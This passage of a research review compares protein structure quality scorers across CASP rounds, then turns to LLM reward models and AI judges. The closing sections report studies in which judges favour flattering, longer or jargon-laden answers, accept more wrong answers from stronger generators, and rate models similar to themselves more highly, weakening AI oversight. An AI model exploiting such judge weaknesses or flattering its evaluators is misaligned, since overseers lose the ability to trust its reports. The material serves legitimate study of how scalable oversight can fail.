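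The advantage in loss over plain consensus, 0.014 on the TM-score scale over 41 complexes, is too small to rely on. Liu and colleagues found that even GATE's larger advantage over plain consensus was not statistically significant. The table has no row for choosing at random, so it is hard to say how much skill a loss of 0.127 represents. But that loss is about half of DProQA's, so the choice of scorer clearly mattered.

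The two columns give conflicting evidence on the claim that single-output scorers come to rank well-formed errors above accurate structures. A scorer that regularly did this would put bad structures first and have a high loss, so VoroMQA-dark's low loss is evidence against the claim, at least at the top of its ranking. Lower down, its scores were so loosely related to quality that it could have given high scores to many wrong structures, which someone using a fixed cutoff would have accepted. DProQA is a better candidate for the predicted failure because its first choices were poor, but the averages do not show whether those choices were well-formed errors or visibly bad structures that it failed to reject.

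Scorers that judge one structure at a time can avoid very low correlations. VoroIF, which entered the contest itself, had a correlation of 0.46 and a loss of 0.157 on the same complexes.

### CASP16: thousands of AlphaFold structures

CASP16, in 2024, tested scorers on two main tasks. In the first, they rated 13,640 structures of 41 complexes, submitted by many research groups. Fadini and colleagues, the official assessors, ranked the scorers by a total that weighted correlation, AUC and selection loss equally. They compared each scorer with the others on every complex and counted any below-average result as zero. A gross failure therefore lowered a scorer's total no more than a slightly below-average result did, so these ranks are a weak guide to occasional serious errors.

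In the companion paper by leading entrants, Fadini and colleagues write that consensus methods generally did best, followed by reference-generating scorers and then single-output scorers. This order did not hold strictly even in the first job. For overall shape, the reference-generating MIEnsembles-Server came first out of 24, consensus methods took second to sixth place, and the best single-output scorers were ninth and tenth. The assessors' plain consensus baseline also came near the top.

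The ranking again changes when scorers are judged only on selection. Liu and colleagues give averages for 36 of the complexes. The consensus baseline had a correlation of 0.64 and a loss of 0.182. GuijunLab-PAthreader, a single-output scorer, had a lower correlation (0.53) but also a lower loss (0.133), about the same as that of MIEnsembles-Server. GuijunLab-QA had the lowest loss of the consensus-based methods, 0.120. Liu and colleagues describe it as a single-output scorer, but its developers say it also compares structures within the pool. A user who needed one good structure would therefore have done better with the best single-output scorer than with plain consensus, and only slightly worse than with the best method of any kind.

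GuijunLab's developers suggest that accuracy estimation may be falling behind structure prediction. They reason that the leading methods all depend on structure predictors, either comparing submitted structures with one another or generating new ones for comparison. This is a guess about relative progress, so it could be right even if every scorer is improving. Scorers did improve at estimating the accuracy of individual interface residues. The leading groups' average correlation with lDDT, calculated the same way both times, rose from 0.50 at CASP15 to 0.67 at CASP16. Consensus methods, which took the first four places, deserve most of the credit. The best single-output scorer, GuijunLab-PAthreader, came sixth.

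The second job was closer to what many biologists do with AlphaFold. MassiveFold, which runs AlphaFold2 many times on the same protein, produced up to 8,040 structures per target, and scorers had to choose the best five. With all the candidates coming from variations on one generator, the usual ranking of scorers only partly held. On complexes of different chains, single-output scorers came third, fifth and seventh. MULTICOM_LLM, which relied mainly on consensus, came 21st on these complexes, though it was first on complexes of identical chains. But the leading groups had similar scores, so small changes in the calculation could alter their ranks.

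SHORTLE, a single-output method that uses no deep learning, performed most consistently across single chains and both kinds of complex. Its score is the sum of eight measures of local geometry, such as overlapping atoms, backbone angles and hydrogen bonds, and is higher for structures whose details resemble those of accurate crystal structures. It ranked fifth, fifth and seventh in the three categories on AlphaFold2's output, which suggests that better generators had not made plausible local geometry useless as a guide to accuracy.

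SHORTLE's developer intended to grade the MassiveFold structures on a scale set by real proteins, but almost all of them fell beyond the bad end of the scale, so he graded them against one another instead. By his strict standard, AlphaFold2's structures were not yet well formed, but the differences in their form were still informative about accuracy. This may stop being true for a generator whose geometry is nearly perfect.

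Another entrant, the ModFOLDdock2 team, had a worse experience with a single-output scorer. The team needed a quick way to choose reference structures from the thousands of candidates, and picked VoroIF because it had done very well at CASP15. For several complexes, the structures VoroIF rated highest had severe clashes, with parts of one chain overlapping another. This resembles drift because VoroIF failed on outputs from a new source, but the errors it missed did not look plausible, since two chains cannot occupy the same space. It seems more likely that VoroIF missed these errors because they were unfamiliar than because it favoured plausible-looking structures, but the team ran no controlled comparison of old and new structures.

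No method was close to perfect at finding the best of the thousands of candidate structures. For each target, Fadini and colleagues took the best structure chosen by any group and ranked it by true quality among all the candidates. Its average rank was 147th by TM-score and 62nd by DockQ. Many candidates were almost identical, so a low rank did not always mean a much worse structure. At least one group found the true best for ten targets by each measure.

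### The generator's own confidence

AlphaFold's ratings of its own structures show how accurate a scorer can be when its developers upgrade it together with the generator, though these ratings are not an independent check.

In the second CASP16 task, most groups selected better structures for single chains and complexes of identical chains than selection by AlphaFold2's confidence scores would have. For complexes of different chains, selection by AlphaFold2's scores was better than every group's. The most useful of these scores, ipTM, estimates how accurately the chains are placed relative to one another.

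The assessors also looked at AlphaFold3's pLDDT, which estimates accuracy separately for each atom. They compared the confidence values from 54 groups with the true accuracy of 93 protein domains. The best results all came from the 25 groups that mostly supplied values for individual atoms, and the top groups among them confirmed that they had used AlphaFold3. Their estimates were still better after averaging over each residue, so finer detail alone did not explain the gain. The assessors concluded that AlphaFold3 judges its own local accuracy better than AlphaFold2 does.

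Another test compared AlphaFold3's confidence with dedicated outside scorers on 130 of its structures, covering 26 complexes. AlphaFold3's confidence ranked among the best methods for scoring residues at interfaces. It was strongest on lDDT, which AlphaFold3 is trained to predict, and weaker on measures of how the chains fit together. The comparison is uneven because AlphaFold3's confidence uses information about how the model built each structure, while consensus methods can use structures from many other groups.

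These results are some evidence against the idea that scorers necessarily become less reliable as generators improve. AlphaFold3 produces better structures than AlphaFold2 in some respects and also estimates their local errors more accurately. A frozen scorer cannot improve in this way. AlphaFold3's results on the fit between chains are weaker, so it could still give confident ratings to good chains in the wrong arrangement.

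### Comparing the rounds

Single-output scorers were behind in the contest in 2012, ahead at selection in 2020 and mostly behind again in 2024. But the task also became harder between 2020 and 2024, when it changed from single chains to complexes, so better predictors may not be the only reason the scorers fell behind. A scorer trained on single chains might do badly on complexes whatever the quality of the structures.

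CASP15 also dropped the two-stage release of structures, which had let the organisers check which entrants were using the pool. Fadini and colleagues recommend bringing it back or asking entrants to declare their scorer's type. The division of CASP16 scorers into consensus, reference-generating and single-output types depends on developers' descriptions of their own methods.

Consensus scoring also has an advantage in CASP because it can compare structures from dozens of groups with different methods, and errors made independently are less likely to agree. A biologist usually has many structures from one program, or only one structure. Liu and colleagues tested the first situation with structures of CASP16 complexes from their own system, MULTICOM4, which is built around AlphaFold. They kept the structures with the highest confidence scores from each of its settings, between 35 and 390 per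 complex. Plain consensus had a correlation of 0.39 on these pools, compared with 0.73 on the CASP15 pools.

The same test comes close to a trial of frozen scorers. GATE had learned from the CASP15 structures and took several single-output scores as inputs, so those scorers presumably stayed unchanged when the team applied it two years later. The correlation for VoroIF-GNN's overall score fell from 0.20 to 0.06 and DProQA's fell from 0.16 to −0.05, but GCPNet-EMA's rose from 0.32 to 0.36 and VoroMQA-dark's stayed close to zero. Selection loss, the gap in quality between the chosen structure and the best available, was lower on the newer structures for four of the five single-output scores in the CASP15 table and rose by only 0.002 for the fifth, VoroMQA-dark.

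This is weaker evidence against drift than it may seem, because the proteins were different and filtering by confidence probably left structures that varied less in quality, which lowers both correlation and loss. DProQA's slightly negative correlation would be expected if well-formed errors had begun to outscore accurate structures, but it would also be unsurprising if the scorer had no skill on these pools.

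CASP17, held in 2026, makes comparison across years harder still because its organisers no longer ask outside scorers to rate single proteins, only the interfaces of complexes. They judge that CASP has shown predictors' own accuracy estimates to be consistently reliable. The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs the contest's website, counted 34 groups in the accuracy category during the season. The organisers scheduled the results for release one day before the conference opened on 30 November 2026. That evening 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in accuracy estimation on all three sets of structures. The information came from the supercomputer centre itself, and the article gives no scores and does not compare single-output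 with consensus methods.

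## Older protein scorers tested on AlphaFold structures

The scorers, proteins and predictors all change from one CASP to the next, so the contest cannot isolate how a better predictor affects an unchanged scorer. Running an existing scorer on AlphaFold2's structures tests this more directly. *3D-equivariant graph neural networks for protein model quality assessment*, the 2023 paper that introduced the scorer EnQA, did this with two older single-output scorers, DeepAccNet and VoroMQA. DeepAccNet, from the Baker group, was among the best at CASP14. VoroMQA rates a structure by how common its atom contacts are in known proteins.

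### DeepAccNet on 56 AlphaFold2 structures

The test set had 56 proteins, with one AlphaFold2 structure each. The proteins' experimental structures came out after May 2020, and none of the proteins shared a structural family with EnQA's training proteins. lDDT measured true quality, and the baseline was AlphaFold2's own estimate of lDDT.

| Scorer | Correlation across the 56 structures | Average error in lDDT | Correlation across residues within a structure |
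|---|---|---|---|
| VoroMQA | 0.34 | 0.407 | 0.36 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.30 |
| AlphaFold2's own confidence | 0.84 | 0.080 | 0.64 |
| EnQA | 0.90 | 0.046 | 0.67 |
| EnQA-MSA | 0.90 | 0.039 | 0.68 |

EnQA-MSA is a version of EnQA with extra input from a language model trained on protein sequences. VoroMQA's scores are not estimates of lDDT, so its average error means little.

DeepAccNet did far worse than AlphaFold2's own confidence, but this does not show that it had become worse at choosing structures. The first column has one structure per protein, so it measures how well a scorer identifies the proteins AlphaFold2 predicted well. Choosing among 100 candidates for one protein is a different task, and a scorer could be good at one and poor at the other. AlphaFold2 also has an advantage, since its confidence draws on how it built the structure and on the evolutionary data behind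 it. DeepAccNet's 0.30 in the last column is harder to dismiss, because that column compares residues within the same structure and differences between proteins cannot explain the result.

Range restriction probably explains part of the low correlation across proteins. A scorer's mean squared error is at least (1 − r²) times the variance of true quality, where r is its correlation with true quality. EnQA-MSA's published mean squared error was 0.0027 and its correlation was 0.90, so the standard deviation of true lDDT in this set was at most about 0.12. If a set of older structures varied twice as much and the scorers' errors stayed the same size, DeepAccNet's correlation would rise substantially by the range formula, to 0.75, but would still be clearly below the 0.95 for AlphaFold2's confidence.

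DeepAccNet's errors were also large in absolute terms. Its mean squared error was 0.0249, whereas giving every structure the average lDDT of 0.80 would have produced an error of at most 0.0145. Shifting and stretching DeepAccNet's scores could have removed more than half of its squared error without changing the ranking. Without that correction, a fixed pass mark would admit too many structures if the scores ran high and too few if they ran low.

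Measuring any fall in DeepAccNet's correlation would require the same calculation on older structures. The EnQA paper also reports tests on 9,501 CASP14 structures of 64 proteins, but scoring about 150 structures per protein is a different task from scoring structures of 56 unrelated proteins. EnQA still beat DeepAccNet on the CASP14 structures, in a version that also compared each structure with five AlphaFold2 predictions for the same protein. Its lead on AlphaFold2's structures therefore does not by itself show that something about the new structures made DeepAccNet perform poorly.

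### What retraining on AlphaFold2 structures achieved

EnQA reached its correlation of 0.90 after training on about 4,900 AlphaFold2 structures, and its developers argue that new scorers are needed for AlphaFold2's structures. But EnQA and DeepAccNet differ in network design and inputs as well as training data. The comparison does not include a DeepAccNet retrained on AlphaFold2 structures or an EnQA trained only on older ones, so it cannot separate the effect of the new training data from the effects of design and inputs.

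EnQA's inputs include AlphaFold2's confidence in each residue, which AlphaFold2 writes into the structure file. EnQA still counts as a single-output scorer because it needs only that file, but copying the confidence values would already give a correlation of 0.84. Training EnQA without them reduced its accuracy on residues more than leaving out any other input. Even without them, EnQA beat DeepAccNet and VoroMQA by a large margin. Its new design and training data therefore also helped, although AlphaFold2's confidence could account for most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.90.

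AlphaFold2's confidence scores tended to overrate its own structures, the kind of error that would lead to wrong structures being accepted. EnQA-MSA's estimates showed no significant bias (p = 0.35). The EnQA paper adds that some of AlphaFold2's apparent overconfidence may be correct, since experimental structures contain errors and a prediction can occasionally be closer to the truth.

EnQA's better correlation did not make it better at choosing structures in a later test. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* (Liu, Neupane and Cheng, 2025) compared five scorers on MULTICOM4 structures for 12 single-chain proteins from CASP16. The structures chosen using EnQA had an average GDT-TS of 0.832 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.835 for AlphaFold2's confidence and 0.836 for plain consensus. The difference between plain consensus and EnQA was statistically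 significant (p = 0.032) but too small to matter in practice. The choice of scorer made little or no difference on 10 of the 12 proteins, so most of the proteins were a weak test of which scorer was better.

### High-quality structures from an older program

AlphaFold2's structures are accurate and come from a new kind of program, and either property could make an older scorer less reliable. Takei and Ishida (2022), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Evaluating Practical Performance of Model Quality Assessment*, tested scorers on accurate structures from MODELLER, an older kind of program that predicts a protein's structure from the known structure of a related protein, called the template.

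They criticised CASP's structures as test material for several reasons, two of which matter here. First, too few of the structures were good. Only 87 of the 239 proteins in CASP11 to CASP13 had any structure above 0.7 GDT-TS, and only 19 had one above 0.9. Second, the pools mixed the output of about 30 programs, so a scorer might do well by recognising the program instead of judging the structure. For example, some scorers use the energy function of Rosetta, a protein modelling package, and could overrate structures from programs that optimise that energy. This would be a very specific kind of preference for plausible-looking structures, and testing on structures from a single program largely avoids it.

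The benchmark has 100 single-domain and 100 multi-domain proteins, with up to 150 structures for each. Takei and Ishida discarded structures below 0.4 GDT-TS and kept only proteins with at least one structure above 0.7. More than half of the proteins had a best structure above 0.9. They also limited the number of near-best structures for each protein, so that a scorer could not succeed simply because there were many excellent ones to pick from.

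DeepAccNet handled these pools fairly well. On single-domain proteins, its average correlation within a protein's pool was 0.75, and the structure it ranked first was 3.3 GDT-TS points (out of 100) below the best. Multi-domain proteins made it easier to mistake good parts arranged wrongly for a good structure, but its correlation there was 0.86 and its first-ranked structure was 2.9 points below the best. Having many good structures in a pool therefore did not by itself make DeepAccNet fail. However, these pools also contained mediocre structures, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than among excellent structures alone.

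Takei and Ishida also broke down the single-domain results by how closely the best template matched the protein's amino-acid sequence. A closer match usually gives a better structure, so this is a rough breakdown by structure quality. The table compares the 24 proteins whose closest template matched at least 80% of the sequence with the other 76. The figures for those 76 are weighted averages of the three lower bands. The first row gives the result of ignoring the scorers and picking the structure with the closest template.

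| Method of choosing | Loss in GDT-TS points, 24 proteins with the closest templates | Loss, other 76 | Correlation, 24 proteins | Correlation, other 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest template | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| ProQ3D | 6.4 | 4.0 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| P3CMQA | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DeepAccNet | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DeepAccNet-Bert | 5.8 | 2.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

All four learned scorers were worse at choosing structures for the proteins with the closest templates. DeepAccNet's loss nearly doubled, although its correlation hardly changed. Range restriction would instead lower the correlation and cause little loss.

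The likely reason is that a very close template can produce one structure that is much better than the rest. For nine of the 100 proteins, one template was clearly closer than the others. On these nine, P3CMQA ordered the structures better overall than template closeness did, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.71, but it often missed the best structure and lost 3.8 points, while taking the closest template lost only 1.9.

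This is a real weakness on good structures, but the evidence is limited. The top band has only 24 proteins, and template similarity is an imperfect measure of quality. The structures also all came from the same program, so the result reflects the quality of the candidates, not a change of generator. A loss of five points is modest when the best structures in the pool are this accurate, and it is hard to describe such a choice as favouring an error.

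*High-accuracy protein model quality assessment using attention graph neural networks* claims more broadly that all existing scorers become less accurate on high-quality structures. Takei and Ishida's results support this claim for selection loss, but their correlation results for DeepAccNet support it only weakly. The paper also introduces QATEN, a single-output scorer whose training penalises mistakes on good structures more heavily.

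CASP15 and CASP16 offer less help on this point. Siciliano, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *EGG*, divided the CASP15 complexes by number of chains, which measures difficulty but not the quality of the candidates. In CASP16, the official assessors, Fadini and colleagues, ranked scorers of overall shape only on complexes with at least one structure that had a TM-score of 0.6 or more. This removed the 3 of 41 complexes for which every structure was poor, but it did not compare good pools with excellent ones. Neither procedure kept the scorer, the proteins and the pool size the same while varying only the quality of the structures, as a clean test would.

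Siciliano and colleagues did find a failure that averages can hide. For many complexes, their CASP15 entry, APOLLO, gave every structure the same score. CASP's assessors then treated the first structure in the list as the top-scoring one, so the loss depended on an arbitrary order. In these cases APOLLO failed to distinguish right structures from wrong ones, but it did not favour plausible-looking errors. Siciliano and colleagues penalised such ties in their own comparison, and their newer scorers, which had a similar design but more training data, rarely produced them.

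### Rare good structures in large pools

A better generator can make scoring harder if it produces a few excellent structures among thousands of poor ones. Neupane, Liu and Cheng (2025) write in *PSBench* that AlphaFold's own confidence scores often fail to rank good structures first when they are rare. The PSBench dataset contains more than a million structures of 79 complexes from CASP15 and CASP16, most made with AlphaFold2 or AlphaFold3. The team's system produced between 712 and 78,410 structures for each CASP16 complex.

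On average, though, selecting structures by AlphaFold2's confidence worked well. Neupane and colleagues report that on the MULTICOM4 pools of CASP16 complexes discussed earlier, this method had a selection loss of 0.106 on the TM-score scale, compared with 0.114 for plain consensus and 0.129 to 0.194 for the single-output scorers. The correlation between AlphaFold2's confidence and true quality was only 0.26. Because the pools held only highly ranked candidates, this comparison cannot show how often selecting by confidence misses rare good structures.

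T1226, one of the 12 single-chain proteins in the MULTICOM4 study, shows the problem. In most of its predicted structures, the end of the chain was a long helix extending away from the rest of the protein. In the real protein, the helices in that region fold back and touch other parts of the chain. AlphaFold3 produced a few structures with the correct fold, the best of which had a GDT-TS of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the structure it ranked first. It gave the top structures with the correct and incorrect folds identical ranking scores. EnQA, AlphaFold2's confidence, plain consensus and the two other scorers in the comparison all chose the wrong fold.

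An extended helix can have normal local geometry, so this is close to the kind of plausible-looking error that the drift hypothesis predicts. Consensus scoring favoured the wrong fold because most of the pool had it. EnQA scores each structure without using the rest of the pool, so the majority could not influence its scores directly. But a scorer that rated both folds equally would also pick the wrong one most of the time, because there were many more structures with that fold. Comparing EnQA's average score for each fold would show whether it rated the wrong one higher.

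Liu and colleagues also describe a case where a newer generator was more confident but less accurate. For T1220s1, one chain of a larger complex, their system submitted a structure from an AlphaFold3 prediction with a confidence of 0.594. A structure from AlphaFold2's version for complexes was more accurate, although its confidence was only 0.384. The two programs may scale confidence differently, so ranking their structures together by confidence can favour the newer program without good reason.

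Older scorers can sometimes retain information that newer methods miss. The CASP16 target T1249v1 can take two different shapes. StrMQA, a scorer that generates its own reference structures and is described in Fadini and colleagues' paper with leading entrants, had produced a correct structure for this target, but left it out of its five references because AlphaFold2's ranking gave it low confidence. StrMQA then chose a structure with a TM-score of 0.377 when the best available had 0.979. DeepAccNet's scores, which StrMQA also used as an input, had a correlation of 0.52 with true quality on this target, compared with −0.31 for VoroIF-GNN, another single-output scorer. One target is weak evidence about either scorer in general, but here the older DeepAccNet was a better guide than comparison with AlphaFold2's preferred structures.

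### The clashes that VoroIF missed

The overlapping chains that VoroIF passed among the MassiveFold structures in CASP16 were not plausible-looking errors. A program can detect such clashes by measuring distances between atoms, and a scorer that rewarded only protein-like geometry should have marked them down.

The error spread because the ModFOLDdock2 team used VoroIF to select up to 40 reference structures per complex, then rated all the others partly by their similarity to those references. When the references contained severe clashes, the later comparisons went wrong too. The team submitted its choices by hand and had no time to inspect them first. For single chains, it took the references from structures that ModFOLD9, a scorer it already trusted, had ranked highest, and it came second in that category. This better result does not prove that ModFOLD9 would have detected the clashes,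 because the two cases differ in the scorer, the kind of protein and the source of the references.

VoroIF rates the contacts between chains, and overlapping chains have many of them. It may therefore have scored impossible overlaps as if they were large, tightly packed interfaces. If so, "plausible-looking" would have to mean scoring well on the features VoroIF uses, because a biologist would have rejected these structures at a glance.

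Another possible explanation is the size of the pool. CASP15 had about 270 structures per complex, while MassiveFold supplied up to 8,040. Suppose that one structure in 500 has a clash that VoroIF badly overrates. A CASP15 pool would have only about a 42% chance of containing such a structure, but a full MassiveFold pool would contain about 16 on average, enough to fill 40% of the 40 reference places. VoroIF would then look much less reliable in the later contest even if its error rate had not changed. Running it on random samples of 270 MassiveFold structures would help separate the two explanations. If clashing structures still ranked first far more often than they had at CASP15, pool size could not be the whole cause.

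## Reward models and AI judges tested on fixed sets of answers

Experiments on language models can separate causes that the protein tests do not. An experimenter can rewrite an answer in a different style, compare right answers with wrong ones, or have one judge assess many generators' answers to the same problems. None of the experiments below trained a generator against the scorer, so the failures do not come from generators that had learned to exploit it.

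### Changing the form and keeping the content

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much the form of an answer alone affects scorers' judgements. They used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The scorers compared these two rewrites. Comparing a rewrite with the original would have isolated the feature less well, because rewriting can change other things about an answer too.

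Four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored one version at a time. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) saw both versions side by side. Three people also chose between the versions in each pair, and their majority vote served as the standard for comparison.

On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The reward models did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with people more than half the time. They did best on list structure, with about 15% disagreement, even though they chose the list version 89.5% of the time. People must usually have preferred the lists too, so a strong preference for a particular form is not in itself a fault. The AI judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also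 chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

On average across the five features, a strong reward model tended to prefer answers with more of the feature (correlation +0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with less (−0.12). This suggests that real reward models give form a weight of its own, as the invented scorer described earlier was assumed to do.

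The rewriting did not always keep the content fixed. In the paper's example of length, the longer answer adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day. Vague answers, by definition, drop specific claims. The samples were also small. With 100 pairs, one scorer's preference rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the 60.1% preference for longer answers is not far from the 50% that would indicate no preference.

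The experiment also has no right or wrong answers, so it cannot show how often a scorer accepts an error because it is well presented. RM-Bench, the 2024 benchmark behind the Schrödinger example, had already varied both correctness and style. But neither study compares old generators with new ones, so neither tests whether scorers come to favour plausible-looking errors as generators improve.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

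A scorer that overvalues form may still choose well if the right answer is better in other ways. Landesberg tested GPT-5's choices directly in the 5,000-prompt study discussed at the start, in which its grades tracked quality less well within a prompt than across prompts. The four candidates for each prompt were much alike. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 picked the best candidate for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from random picking.

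The study also had a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation between GPT-5's grades and the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82. Choosing answers by GPT-5's grades then achieved 67.2% of the possible gain over random choice, up from 21.0%.

Adding a bad answer that the judge never picks lowers the average quality of a random pick, so the judge's advantage over random choice grows even though the judge has not improved. The selection loss does not change, because the best answer and the judge's pick stay the same.

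Conversely, if a new generator no longer produces obvious failures, a frozen judge's share of the possible gain can drop sharply even though users lose nothing. Its correlation can drop in the same way under range restriction. Selection loss is therefore safer to compare across generations.

Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only a stand-in for true quality. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. On 512 such problems from the PPE collection, with 32 candidate answers each, the judge's correlation with correctness was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within a problem, and selecting by its scores captured only 30% of the possible gain. The two correlations were closer than in the main study because only 30% of the variation in correctness was between problems, compared with 81% of the variation in that study's reference scores.

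Scoring answers one at a time did much better on 300 prompts from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, with four candidates each. It captured 86.7% of the possible gain, and the correlation within a prompt was 0.63. Because single-output scoring can choose well on some sets of answers and badly on others, a judge's result on one benchmark is a poor guide to how it will do on the close candidates that a good generator produces.

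The share of the possible gain captured also varied by judge. When Landesberg gave 500 prompts to five more judges, GPT-5.2 captured 69.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 47.7% and Llama-3.3-70B 18.6%. For all five, the correlation within prompts was lower than the overall correlation. These figures depend heavily on the sample, however. GPT-5 captured 21.0% in the main study but 79.8% in a pilot on 40 prompts.

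A pilot on 24 prompts came closest to the way developers often use best-of-n selection. One generator, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all four candidates, GPT-4.1-mini graded them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main study, but GPT-4.1-mini captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% figure is unreliable because the pilot had so few prompts.

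Two simple repairs did not solve the problem. Recalibrating the scores to match quality more closely raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the judges, but made almost no difference to selection because it keeps candidates in the same order. Direct comparison had looked promising in Landesberg's test on separate pairs, but it did worse than separate grading when judges compared all six pairs among four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain with direct comparison and 26.2% with separate grading, while GPT-5 captured 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. These tests were small, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5.

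### Keeping the judge and changing the generator

Testing for drift requires keeping the judge the same and changing the generator, as Zhou and colleagues did in the study described earlier. They used 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general academic knowledge and 901 in reasoning about text. Nearly all their judges accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B.

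Stronger generators fail mainly on harder problems, which could have explained the rise. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues measured false acceptance only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. They counted one wrong answer per problem from each generator, so that every problem had equal weight. The pattern held in all three subjects. In mathematics, it also held when they changed the prompt to have the judge solve the problem first, and when they changed it to have the judge check the solution step by step.

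Mistakes in the answer keys could produce a similar pattern. If a key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it is wrongly marked as mistaken. But the comparison uses the same problems for every generator, which limits this effect. Even if 10% of those problems had faulty keys, they could account for at most 10 points of the 51-point rise for Qwen2.5-72B.

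The likely explanation is the decline in surface errors mentioned earlier. Zhou and colleagues measured this decline by having GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The decline fits the idea that judges accept plausible-looking errors more often, but it does not prove that the absence of surface errors caused the extra acceptances. A stricter test would take only wrong answers without surface errors and compare how often judges accept them from weak and strong generators. If the rates were equal, the decline in surface errors would explain the whole rise in acceptances.

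A fixed pass mark could also produce such a rise in false acceptance, even if the judge ranked answers as well as before. Suppose the judge gives each answer a hidden score and accepts those above the pass mark, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that it accepts 90% of a weak generator's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. If a stronger generator's better form raised all its scores by the same amount, the gap between the curves would stay the same. The judge could then accept 83% of the wrong answers, but it would also accept 99.7% of the right ones. Acceptance of right answers did approach 100% for the strongest generators, so a fixed pass mark may account for much of the rise in false acceptance. Numerical scores would be needed to find out.

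### Fewer errors caught, more reliable approvals

A rising false acceptance rate does not mean that the accepted answers are getting worse. Imagine a judge that always accepts 90% of right answers. It accepts 20% of the wrong answers from a generator that is right half the time, and 60% of those from a generator that is right 90% of the time. For 1,000 answers from each, the results are:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
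|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 450 of 500 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 500 | 60 of 100 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 7% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 11% | 69% |

The judge accepts three times as large a share of the stronger generator's errors, but the answers it accepts are more often right because the stronger generator makes far fewer errors. Even if the judge accepted every wrong answer from the stronger generator, only 11% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Its rejections become unreliable, however, since most of the stronger generator's rejected answers are right.

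Someone deciding whether to trust an approved answer needs to know what share of approved answers are wrong. But if they are using the judge to find a generator's remaining errors, they need the false acceptance rate, and by that measure the judge has become much worse.

The judge also adds less. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define "verifier gain" in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented example, it falls from 32 percentage points to 3. They tested the measure on 144 pairings of generator and judge, in which the generator retried until the judge accepted an answer or it had made ten attempts. The calculated gain predicted the actual gain well.

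Zhou and colleagues saw the same loss of value with GPT-4o as the judge, on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. Before filtering, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points in accuracy. Among the answers GPT-4o accepted, the gap was only 2.5 points, because the judge caught more of the weaker model's errors. Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time, and filtering raised this only to 95.4%.

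### Judges that share a generator's mistakes

A judge may also accept an error because it would have made the same one. In that case, it will accept the error as readily in clumsy prose as in polished prose.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this possibility by measuring how similar models' answers are, with an allowance for accuracy:

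κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. The measure corrects for this because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two that are each right half the time. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

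Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 across judges after allowing for accuracy.

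In one comparison, a generator's similarity to the judge mattered more than its strength. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If those accuracies also held for the free-text answers, and the judge accepted 90% of right answers from both models, it accepted about 58% of the weaker Qwen model's wrong answers and 43% of the stronger Llama model's.

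Similarity may nevertheless become a bigger problem as generators improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured similarity only between models from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, a strong judge will share more of a strong generator's mistakes, even when different companies made them. This is a correlation, and the study does not directly measure how often judges accept errors from weak and strong generators.

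### Whether stronger judges close the gap

Lu and colleagues tested whether stronger models make better judges, using 21 models on nine benchmarks. They separated judgements of a model's own answers, answers from its family and answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Using a stronger judge to keep up with improving generators therefore helps a little, if the judge comes from a different family.

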